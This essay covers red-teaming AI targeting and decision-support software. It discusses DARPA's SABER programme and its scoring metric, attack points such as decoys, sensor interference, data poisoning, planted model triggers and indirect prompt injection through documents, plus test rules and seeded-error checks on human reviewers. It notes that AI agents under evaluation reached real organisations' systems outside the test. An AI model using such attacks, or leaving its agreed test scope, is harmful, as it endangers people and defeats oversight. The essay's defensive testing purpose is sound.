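A permanent red team's independence depends on its place in the hierarchy. Oren writes that most US red teams sit in intelligence sections. That is an awkward place for testing targeting software. If CENTCOM's intelligence staff were responsible for the Minab entry, a red team within that staff would have had to report its own chief's failure. A red team that tests such software should answer to the commander or the chief of staff.

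A visiting team avoids that problem and can bring specialists whom no single command could hire. But if it comes twice a year, it sees only two of the invented headquarters' twelve or so model versions. Demand for visiting teams is also likely to exceed supply. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E was still developing its methods for attacking AI systems, and its existing teams were short of staff. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is now working on the same problem through its SABER programme.

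Gerber's third proposal is to teach all planners to test assumptions, starting with a module of perhaps two hours, with more for senior planners. Oren would go further and place trained people in every unit down to the battalion by adding a red-team qualification to existing posts. This avoids creating new posts, but existing staff would still have to find the time. A two-hour module also will not teach planners to build decoys that fool a vision model.

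The vendor's testers know the model best, and a command should take their results into account, but they have an interest in the product passing. FAS wants the Pentagon to take over the lead on testing from vendors because the Pentagon's staff know the missions, the classified threats and the unusual cases that outsiders are unlikely to reproduce. Palantir's disclaimer about the data behind the Minab strike suggests that a vendor's tests would not cover such data. Vendors can also keep other testers out. DOT&E reported in 2023 that limited access to companies' proprietary cloud systems had prevented independent assessment of how well those systems would survive an attack. A contract should settle the red team's access before the software arrives.

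An AI model may not be able to replace a human red team. Oren describes a Marine Corps Forces Reserve study that used ChatGPT as the red team in a wargame. ChatGPT's advice looked impressive at first but did not form a coherent strategy. The Marine Corps Gazette published that result in July 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models. A more lasting worry is that a model might share the blind spots of the system it is testing, especially if both come from the same company.

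Gerber's fourth proposal is to study what works and then match the form of the red team to the command. She would give a permanent capability to commands that constantly revise high-stakes plans, such as European Command and Indo-Pacific Command, and outside reviews to those that plan less often, such as Africa Command. That rule is sensible for war plans, but for targeting software the number of recommendations per day also matters, because a command that rarely changes its plans may still approve strikes every day. The invented headquarters handles 200 nominations a day, so it needs people on site. It keeps its team of four and borrows specialists for the attack campaign. Its planners help audit assumptions, and the vendor provides its own test results and a list of known faults.

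### The case for speed, and the capacity to test

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wants new models in use quickly. In its AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers". He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

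There are good reasons to update models quickly. People can die because of an old model's error that its successor would have avoided. Real users find faults that testers did not imagine, and Hegseth wants their feedback within days. He also wants updates to arrive faster than the enemy can adapt, and a decoy that an opponent has spent months perfecting against one version may fail against the next. A force that can change models quickly is also safer if a supplier withdraws or falls behind. In June, NSPM-11 turned much of this into presidential policy. It calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay" and from several vendors.

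Kane and Chaudhry reply that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. It cleared more AI vendors without adding evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match. They add that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because if nobody has identified a model's failures, operators learn to distrust it and then work around it.

Kane and Chaudhry's criticism of NSPM-11 is less well supported. They write that it mandates new models within a month, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text. They also say that it names no office responsible for assurance, but the White House did give the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days, until about 3 October, to submit standard test methods. They are right that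 the memorandum directs no money to assurance, and it does not specify who would apply those methods inside a headquarters.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published figures on 14 October that support the capacity argument. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan, 29 remained incomplete in April. A council meant to share solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four components told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

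The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

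The GAO counted oversight staff, not the people who test targeting software, and its ten projects come from more than 300, some of them at an early stage. It did not measure how well any model performs. The most relevant finding is that three officials did not know about monitoring, because a red team cannot schedule tests after fielding if nobody has decided to monitor the system. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports the GAO's view that responsible practices make faster adoption possible.

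How long a new version should be held back for testing depends on how often new versions bring new faults. As a rough illustration, suppose that the old version at the invented headquarters makes one more bad nomination a day than the new one, so a three-day test leads to three extra bad nominations. Suppose too that some new versions have a fresh fault that would add one bad nomination a day over 30 days of use, and that the test always finds it and the vendor fixes it before release. The test is then worth the delay if more than one version in ten has such a fault. For a ten-day test, which leads to ten extra bad nominations, the threshold is one in three. Both thresholds double if the test finds only half of the faults, and fall to a fifth of their value if the fault is five times as bad.

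So Hegseth's argument is a good reason to avoid long tests of versions that are usually sound, but a poor reason to skip a three-day test, which takes up a tenth of his 30-day target. One exception is when the old version has a dangerous flaw that the new one repairs. The commander can then release the new version at once, run the test during its first three days of use, and have two people examine every nomination until the results are in.

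### Delay and wargames

Planners also object that questioning assumptions slows them down. Gerber answers that checking work along the way is part of planning, and that discovering mid-campaign that a partner's forces cannot sustain operations may set the campaign back months or years. Oren, who supports red teams just as strongly, concedes that planning with them may take longer because they split people into smaller groups and use unfamiliar exercises. Red teaming probably does lengthen planning, as Oren says, but the time seems well spent, as Gerber argues, if the team finds something. A commander can check this by looking at whether an audit has changed any plan or prompted any new check in six months. If it hasn't, either the assumptions are sound or the questions are too easy, and a visiting team could help find out which.

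Gerber argues that red teaming does not undermine cooperation, because a red team tests the logic of a plan and does not second-guess the commander. This is easier to believe when the team joins every review at a fixed point than when it appears only after a complaint. Some critics say that red teams find problems but nothing changes. Gerber responds that planners should have to record why they set a finding aside, as US intelligence analysts must already do when they set aside credible alternatives.

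Wargames do not reliably do the red team's job. Gerber points out that a plan can perform well in a wargame while depending on false assumptions about partners, supplies or politics. With targeting software, the game itself can contain the false assumption. Suppose the umpires and players identify buildings from the same database. If it lists a school as a barracks, everyone will treat the school as a barracks, and the umpires will score a strike on it as a success.

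## Attacking the model, its data and its sensors

The hypothetical headquarters gives its red team 240 hours in every 30 days to attack an isolated copy of the decision-support system. An enemy can often change the system's recommendations without attacking the model, the most obvious target. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight points on a diagram of a military AI system where an attacker could interfere, most of them outside the model. Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, DARPA's programme for red teaming AI on the battlefield, complains in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on these attacks has been "overly focused on the model". Majumdar and colleagues make the same complaint about work on generative AI and propose red teaming at two levels, one for the model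 and one for the whole system throughout its development.

Bastian's eight points fall into four places: the physical scene, the sensor and its data link, the stored data, and the model. A system that includes a language model adds a fifth, the documents that the model reads. For all five, a successful attack in the laboratory is weak evidence that the attack would work in the field. DARPA, in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks where they had complete control over the data and access to the AI's internals. In its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA treats those results as an upper bound on how effective attacks can be, and says that whether attacks will reach that bound in practice is an open question.

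### The physical scene

An attacker who alters the scene needs no access to the network. Camouflage, a dummy launcher or an adversarial patch (a printed pattern that a vision model misreads) may be enough if the attacker can place it where a sensor will detect it and has some idea of what the model responds to. The National Academies cite an experiment in which small changes led a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

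A successful attack causes the system to show a wrong label or no label on the analyst's screen. An analyst can reject the label if the system marks a lorry as a launcher, but a missed launcher is harder to catch because nobody reviews objects the system hasn't marked.

Outdoors, an attacker cannot control many of the factors that affect an image. DARPA lists the angle of view, light, weather, glare, the movement of both sensor and object, and the processing that each sensor applies to its own data. As an invented example, suppose that a pattern on a decoy fools a model in 90 percent of single laboratory images but only 40 percent of images taken from aircraft. Suppose also that the system nominates an object only if the model identifies it as a target in at least three of five images. If the results are independent across images, the system would nominate the decoy 99 percent of the time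 in the laboratory and 32 percent of the time in the field. An enemy who set out ten such decoys would still get about three of them nominated.

### The sensor and its data link

An attacker can disturb a sensor with radio or other emissions, a form of electronic warfare, or break into the link that carries its data. Disturbing the sensor requires knowledge of it and a transmitter within range, while breaking into the link requires a weakness in the network.

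Staff will usually notice crude jamming, because the picture disappears or fills with noise. DARPA also suggests that an attacker could use emissions more subtly, altering the readings of sensors in several parts of the spectrum just enough to mislead the model. The picture could then look normal to a person.

In the field, an attacker often has to fool several sensors at once. A false radar return, for example, has no matching vehicle in the satellite image. Whether this mismatch protects the headquarters depends on how the software combines its sources. If it reduces conflicting readings to a single confidence score, the targeting analyst may see "70 percent" and never learn that one sensor found nothing. The red team can test this by feeding conflicting data to a copy of the software and checking what the screen shows.

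### The stored data

Attackers can go after both the stored records that staff use today and the examples that developers will use to train the next model. An attacker needs a stolen login or an accomplice inside to alter a record in the target database. The altered record looks ordinary to reviewers, and testing the model will not reveal that it is false.

Altering training data, known as data poisoning, takes longer to have an effect. In DARPA's example, an attacker gets into the data store used for retraining and makes the next model perform worse in one environment but still perform well on test ranges. That model would pass a release test that replays only familiar cases.

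An enemy may be able to poison training data without breaking into any computer system. If a force retrains its model on images from the current campaign, the enemy can influence what those images contain. The National Academies describe this as an inherent trade-off, because retraining on operational data also keeps the model current.

Poisoning is an uncertain method, though, because it works only if the developers select the altered data, fail to clean it and train on enough of it to change the model. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asked whether the defenders in SABER would definitely retrain on the red team's poisoned data. DARPA replied that there were "no guarantees necessarily", although it would test poisoned data pipelines.

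Test data also needs protection. The National Academies warn that if an enemy manipulates the data, testers may miss important operational scenarios. The invented headquarters replays 600 stored nominations for every release, so it should keep them on a separate machine and check before each replay that nobody has changed them.

The National Academies recommend "zero trust", an approach in which a network keeps checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program, including those already inside. They write that it covers "much, if not all" of the ways to attack an AI system. That seems too optimistic, because authentication can establish that an image came from the right satellite, but the satellite may have photographed a decoy. They acknowledge elsewhere in the study that camouflage and deception remain possible even with strong cyber defences.

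### The model

A direct attack on the model changes or copies its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The attacker needs access to the servers or to the supply chain for the model's software and data. Less directly, an attacker can send the model many inputs and study its answers, which can reveal some of its training data and its weak points. Users will see nothing unusual while an attacker steals or probes the model, or before a hidden trigger planted in it is activated.

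In 2023, the National Academies concluded that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with traditional protections, but added that an attack developed on a more accessible model may also work on the protected one. This exception probably matters more now that the Pentagon wants to field commercial models so soon after their release, because an enemy could rehearse on the public version. The military version may have different instructions and safeguards that would defeat some of the rehearsed attacks, but the enemy can try thousands in private before using one.

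Developers can defend a model by training it on examples of known attacks. According to the National Academies, this training often worsens the model's ordinary performance as it increases resistance, and it does not work against new attacks. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) add in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. A headquarters may therefore have to accept a weakness and restrict how staff use the system, for instance by refusing any nomination that depends on a single image.

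### The documents a language model reads

A language model receives both its instructions and its source material as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a report, web page or message, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the model, only to a source the system will read, such as a website that the headquarters monitors.

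Planting a false report is an older tactic that can also deceive human readers. An injected instruction can target the model alone, and a person skimming the source may overlook it. The user may then see a fluent summary that omits a sentence about a clinic next to the target. A reviewer can find that sentence by opening the source, but one who has come to trust the summaries may not look.

Demonstrations of this attack may also exaggerate what an enemy can do. The enemy does not know which documents the system will retrieve, how it will shorten them or what other reports will appear beside them. The enemy also doesn't normally see the model's answer, which makes a failed attempt hard to improve. But planting a document takes very little effort, and an enemy can plant hundreds.

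### SABER

SABER is an ambitious public attempt to find out which attacks work outside the laboratory. DARPA's *SABER* page gives its scope as autonomous ground and air systems that forces could deploy within one to three years. The programme lasts 24 months and combines four types of attack:

- **Physical:** changing the scene, for instance with printed patterns.
- **Adversarial AI:** designing inputs that exploit the way a model classifies things.
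- **Cyber:** getting into databases, sensors or servers.
- **Electronic warfare:** disturbing sensors and data links with emissions.

The red team links these attacks into sequences. It might break into a vehicle's computer to copy the model's weights, use them to design a pattern meant to fool the model, and place a printed copy beside the road. Researchers in laboratory studies tend to skip the first step because they already have the weights.

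Under the call for bids, SABER's red team gets no advance access, such as passwords, model weights or back doors installed on the sensors. In its answers to bidders, however, DARPA said that the team will get general information about each system and that the experiments will compare several levels of access. These range from "white-box", in which the model is fully open to the attacker, to "hidden-box", which seems to mean that the attacker cannot even query it. The comparison should be more useful than a single strict rule because it can show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

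After four months of preparation, DARPA plans two nine-month exercises, followed by two months for writing up. Each exercise has week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. The team uses only existing tools in month one to set a baseline. It adds the contractors' new tools in the later experiments.

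This schedule makes the results harder to interpret. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools can assess systems more effectively than a team without them. But the plan compares the team with its own earlier performance, and by month nine the team will have had eight more months to learn how the vehicle behaves, so practice will account for part of any improvement. A second team that kept the old tools throughout would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice, but DARPA's published plan does not appear to include one.

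DARPA does not appear to have published any exercise results. It told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, which would put the first exercise between March and November 2026. The actual dates may be later, since companies were still announcing contracts in the spring. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award in February. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on 4 May, with field tests still to come. Much of the outcome may never become public, because participants need secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. DARPA told bidders that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities, not in defence, though the red team will share what it learns with the systems' developers.

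SABER applies only indirectly to decision support because it covers autonomous vehicles and discriminative models, which classify sensor data rather than generate text or images. DARPA excluded language models. SABER's results should help most at the detection step of targeting, where similar models label objects in imagery. They will be much less useful for judging ranked lists, summaries or courses of action. A vehicle under attack slows down or stops, but a targeting system under attack can keep producing a list that looks normal. SABER also leaves out attacks that bypass the AI, such as seizing a vehicle's steering, so a headquarters still needs its cyber red team.

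### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA measures its red team with a single number, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the share of the system's normal performance that remains under attack. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in a given exercise. The score rises if an attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less. DARPA's targets are 10 percent above the baseline by month three, 20 percent by month six and 40 percent by month nine.

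This example uses invented figures and sets all three weights at 1/3. In month one, an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 10 kilometres an hour to 6, so P is 0.6. With T at 0.5 and C at 0.2, the score is 2.31. By month six, the team can cut the speed to 4 kilometres an hour (P = 0.4) and works faster (T = 0.4) at the same cost. The score rises 30 percent to 3.0, which beats the month-six target but would fall short of the month-nine target.

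An attack that has no effect leaves the vehicle at full speed, so P is 1. If the attack is quick and cheap, with T and C both at 0.1, it scores 2.5, which is higher than the first attack, which cut the vehicle's speed by 40 percent. Doing nothing, with T and C both at 0, would score 3.0, the same as the best attack in the example.

This can happen because the formula adds the three quantities, so savings in time and money can offset a lack of damage. With equal weights, an attack scores higher than doing nothing only if the share of performance it destroys is larger than T and C combined. The month-one attack destroys 0.4 of the vehicle's performance, but its T and C total 0.7.

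Giving more weight to performance helps. If a is 0.8 and the other two weights are 0.1 each, the two real attacks score 1.82 and 2.63, and the useless one scores 1.22. But the score then rises 45 percent from the first real attack to the second, which would meet the month-nine target that they missed with equal weights. DARPA says the weights may differ between the ground and drone exercises, which is reasonable, but it should fix them before each exercise begins. It could also set a minimum effect and compare time and cost only among attacks that reach it.

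Two details in Bastian's slides could also confuse readers. He calls the inverse of the score a proxy for operational security risk, but the inverse falls as attacks get better, so a low number would have to mean high risk. For the drones, his slides use the mission failure rate as the measure of performance under attack, and dividing that rate by the normal success rate would make P rise as the damage increased. The definition in the call for bids avoids the problem by dividing performance under attack by performance without it.

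DARPA says the metric should reveal a range of workable trade-offs, so its teams may well examine damage, time and cost separately. A headquarters that adapts the metric should also report them separately. For a targeting system, P could be the share of real missile launchers that still appear in the day's first 30 nominations. If ten launchers normally appear and decoys reduce that to four, P is 0.4. The commander can understand "six launchers disappeared from the list" without the formula.

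### Automated red teaming and large trials

A small team cannot write a full set of attacks by hand every time a vendor changes its model. Automated red teaming uses software to generate or select attacks, run them against a system and score the responses. In early 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies to include automated red teaming in an "evaluation harness", a common test rig that can connect to any vendor's model. Peck reports in Military Times that DIU wants the harness to support "the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is a partner in the request.

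The project is called Mystic Depot, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. It is meant to test models continuously on unclassified, secret and top-secret work, using benchmarks that developers cannot easily game. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes a requirement to simulate "operational stress and network degradation", which would show how a model performs when its connections fail. DIU also wants to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. In 2023 the National Academies found that the effects of attacks on people working with AI were poorly understood, and this comparison would help fill that gap. Bids were due by 24 March, and it seems no vendor has been publicly named.

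A harness of this kind would suit the invented headquarters' monthly release test, because it could run the same attacks on the old and new models. But it could not run physical tests, such as flying a drone past a lorry covered in netting. SABER can run those tests but excludes language models. Judging by their public descriptions, neither programme sets out to test a complete decision-support system, in which a language model's summary can confidently repeat a vision model's mistake, so the headquarters has to test the connection between the two models itself.

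People also have to read what the software finds. If an automated tool runs 10,000 attacks overnight and flags 2 percent of the responses, the team has 200 cases to read, which takes 20 hours at six minutes each. The tool can also score only the failures that someone has defined. Detecting that a model has revealed a forbidden name is much easier than detecting that it left out a sentence that would have changed the commander's decision.

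*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public trials of attacks on AI agents, which are models that can act by using other software. Human contestants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, or about one in 30, led an agent to break its rules. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

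That rate is not an estimate for a military headquarters, because the models date from 2025 and the contestants could read an agent's reply and adjust their next attempt, which an enemy planting a report usually cannot do. The trial does show why a red team should record the number of attempts as well as successes. Without both numbers, a reader cannot tell whether an attack worked once in five attempts or once in 5,000.

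### Twelve days of attacks

The fictional headquarters divides its 240 hours as follows. The borrowed specialists do much of the work on the scene and the sensors, where the permanent team has the least experience.

| Point of entry | Hours | Test on the isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | 70 | Photograph decoys on a training range from several heights and angles, then submit the images |
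| Sensor and link | 40 | Add false or missing readings to recorded sensor data |
| Stored data | 40 | Alter 20 records in a copied database and see which checks notice |
| Model | 20 | Plant a trigger and test the monitoring software; examine the vendor's own results |
| Documents | 50 | Place misleading instructions in copied reports; read the cases that the automated tool flags |
| Full sequence | 20 | Combine the two most successful attacks, starting without passwords |

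The team spends few hours on the model because it has little access to the model's internals and the vendor can test them better. If an intelligence report suggested that an enemy had reached the vendor's servers, the team would move hours from the scene to the model. Testing the full sequence of attacks matters because two attacks that work separately may not work together. For instance, a way to alter records is of little use to an enemy who cannot get into the database.

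### Rules for testing near live networks

A careless test can cause the harm that it was supposed to prevent. A false report that leaks out of the isolated copy could become a real target nomination, and jamming does not stop at the edge of a training area. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams adopt the formal rules of engagement that cyber red teams already use, partly because these make the two sides accountable to each other. At the invented headquarters, the commander signs these rules before the campaign begins:

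1. **Written limits.** The order names the copy under attack, the permitted methods, the dates and the people who know about the test.
2. **No way out.** The copy has no connection to the internet, the live target list or any system that issues orders. Before the first attack, a network engineer tries to reach all three from inside the copy and confirms that the attempts fail.
3. **Separate accounts.** Testers use passwords that work only on the copy and expire on the last day.
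4. **Marked data.** Every false image, record and report carries a tag that the live system rejects. If the team creates 300 false items, it has to account for all 300 at the end.
5. **No live emissions.** The team adds interference to recordings. Any real transmission needs a range, approved frequencies and a warning to nearby units.
6. **An outside observer.** Someone who is not on the red team watches the copy's network traffic and can disconnect it without asking permission.
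7. **Automatic stops.** Testing ends at once if an unexpected connection appears, a tagged item goes missing or real operations need the staff or equipment.
8. **Protected results.** The team stores its attack tools and records as carefully as war plans, because an enemy could use them.

The second and sixth rules matter most if the attacker is itself an AI agent. In several cases in 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached the systems of real organisations that had no part in the test, so telling an agent to stay within the agreed scope is not enough. The headquarters should give such an agent no more access than it would give an untrusted visitor, and the barriers around the agent should hold even if it ignores every instruction.

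Some weaknesses, such as a forgotten account or an unlisted data feed, exist only on the live network and will not appear in a copy. The cyber red teams that already operate against combatant commands should look for these instead of the decision-support red team, because they have standing authority and experience in avoiding damage to live systems. The headquarters can ask one of them to look for a route to the target database, the training data and the model's servers, and to stop once it has shown that the route exists. The decision-support team can then reproduce the rest of the attack on its copy.

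## Testing whether the staff catch the system's errors

After twelve days of attacks, the red team at the fictional headquarters knows what an enemy could make the software recommend, but not whether the reviewers would approve it. CSET advises commanders to judge the people and the machine as a single system. Their combined performance can get worse even as the model improves. Suppose an old model makes two bad nominations a day and the reviewers stop 80 percent of them, so an average of 0.4 a day get through. A new model makes one a day, but the reviewers trust it more and stop only half of them, so an average of 0.5 a day get through.

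*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. These errors include acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no warning. The second kind may have occurred before the Minab strike.

People can also reject correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew had rejected correct output from the ship's Aegis combat system, according to Kahn and colleagues. A test of the staff therefore has to count the good recommendations they reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

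### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

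People with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to change an answer on the AI's advice. The researchers' statistical model put their willingness at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make staff more reliant on the software. But the figures include participants who switched to a correct answer, so they measure reliance, not error. The participants were also members of the public rather than military staff.

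In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier trials, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 percent chance of following it, against 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

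The result is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of it is due to military training. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and the two surveys were three years apart. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they say they cannot prove its cause.

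They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably exaggerates the problem. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of the nine test conditions, the design would produce about 524 trials with AI advice. They count 516, so their total seems to include trials in which the cadet had already given the answer the AI then recommended. If so, many of the "rejections" were cadets keeping an answer that was already right.

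Neither experiment could test whether people fail to act when the software gives no warning, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A targeting reviewer also has several sources to consult and, at the invented headquarters, 30 minutes instead of ten seconds. A headquarters has to test its own staff to find out whether the extra time helps or goes unused.

### What the DASH experiments measured

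The US Air Force has run a series of experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), with working battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In each experiment, software teams spend about two weeks building AI tools with the battle managers, who then work through simulated problems with and without the tools. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, linked three tools in one workflow.

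| Event | Task | Reported speed | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | One step in battle management | Seven times faster with AI | Similar for software and people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | AI: 10 options in about 8 seconds; people: 3 in about 16 minutes | Similar for software and people; one tool's options about 70 percent valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce courses of action | AI: under a minute; people: about 19 minutes | Best tool 97 percent viable; people 48 percent |
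| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons, produce courses of action | Five or six tasks in the time of one | None published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions against targets, produce courses of action | Faster, with no figure | None published |

A human-level error rate is less reassuring when the software produces far more options than people do. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). If 70 percent of 6,000 options are valid, 1,800 are not, and checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take a person 100 hours. In practice, operators look mainly at the top of the list. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes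 tools that ranked the options and often gave reasons. The share of valid options among the first five would therefore be more useful to a commander than the average over thousands.

The mistakes in DASH 2 were also hard to see. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he described the errors as subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, in which the AI recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. An operator who checked only that the target was real and the weapon available could approve that pairing.

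Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports the most striking figures, from DASH 3. The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, one hour to solve them and unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the entire briefing package so its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

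The 97 percent figure also gives little indication of whether developers have fixed the infrared error. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects, such as airfield closures, themselves.

The Air Force has published less about accuracy since then. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), the project's director says analysis of MASH is continuing and early trends show faster decisions. Henley's official account of the July experiment, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes measurements of how operators worked but gives neither the number of operators nor an error rate. Errors matter more when tools work in sequence. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

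The published results don't report what share of the software's bad options operators rejected. A DASH 3 participant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the system. Whether that trust is justified depends on how reliably operators find the other 20 percent. The Air Force could measure this in its next experiment by adding 20 options it knows are invalid and counting how many the operators accept.

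### How to seed an error

These planted options are called seeded errors, and the share that staff detect and stop is called the catch rate. A careless choice of errors can make the rate meaningless.

The red team starts by writing errors that the system could plausibly make. Its best sources are near misses, results from the attack campaign and faults that users have reported. Choosing an infrared weapon for use in cloud is a good model, but sending a tank on an air mission would be too obvious an error to test the staff. Some errors should be omissions, such as a summary without its sentence about a clinic, to test whether staff notice a problem when nothing prompts them.

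Someone outside the red team then tries to find each error using only the information available to a reviewer. If this person cannot find an error, reviewers are not at fault for missing it, and it does not belong in the catch rate. Kahn and colleagues excluded their harder trials for the same reason. Part of the aircraft was hidden in those trials, so participants could not check the advice. An undetectable error is still worth recording as a fault in the data or the display.

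Next, the team mixes the errors with ordinary recommendations. The false items need normal reference numbers and believable sources, and they should arrive at irregular times because reviewers will soon notice a regular schedule. Staff should know that the commander has authorised planting errors, but not which items are false. If a reviewer finds one, the team asks that person not to discuss it until the run ends, or the rest of the shift will start looking for the same mistake.

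For every seeded error, the team records:

- who stopped it, and at which step;
- the reason that person gave;
- which sources they opened;
- how many minutes they spent on it.

The reason for rejecting a strike matters. If a school is wrongly listed as a target and a reviewer rejects the strike only because the aircraft lacks fuel, the reviewer has not found the error and would approve the strike once a tanker arrived. The step at which staff catch an error also matters, because an error that only the military lawyer notices has already passed the analysts, and the lawyer may be absent next time.

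The team also varies one feature at a time. CSET warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. The team can test this by giving half the reviewers a seeded error with a fluent explanation and the other half the same error without one. If reviewers who see the explanation catch the error less often, the headquarters should reconsider displaying explanations, even if users like them.

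Finally, the red team meets with the staff to tell them what it did. It shows every false item to everyone who saw one, explains how a reviewer could have found it, and asks those who missed it what they were thinking at the time. Without this meeting, a reviewer who read a false report about a warehouse may remember it weeks later as fact. Commanders should not punish individuals for missing a seeded error. If they do, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, which will raise the catch rate but worsen their judgment.

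### What airport screening shows

Airports have used a version of this method for many years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag while screeners are working. After the screener flags the bag or lets it pass, the machine displays a message that the threat was artificial, and supervisors can review the record.

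In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger concluded that supervisors need to combine many results before judging a screener, and that the stored pictures have to be numerous and representative. The difficulty of each picture also matters, since a gun seen from the side is easier to recognise than one seen end-on. A headquarters that seeds a few dozen errors a month can therefore judge a whole workflow much better than it can judge one reviewer.

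Research on visual search has also found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

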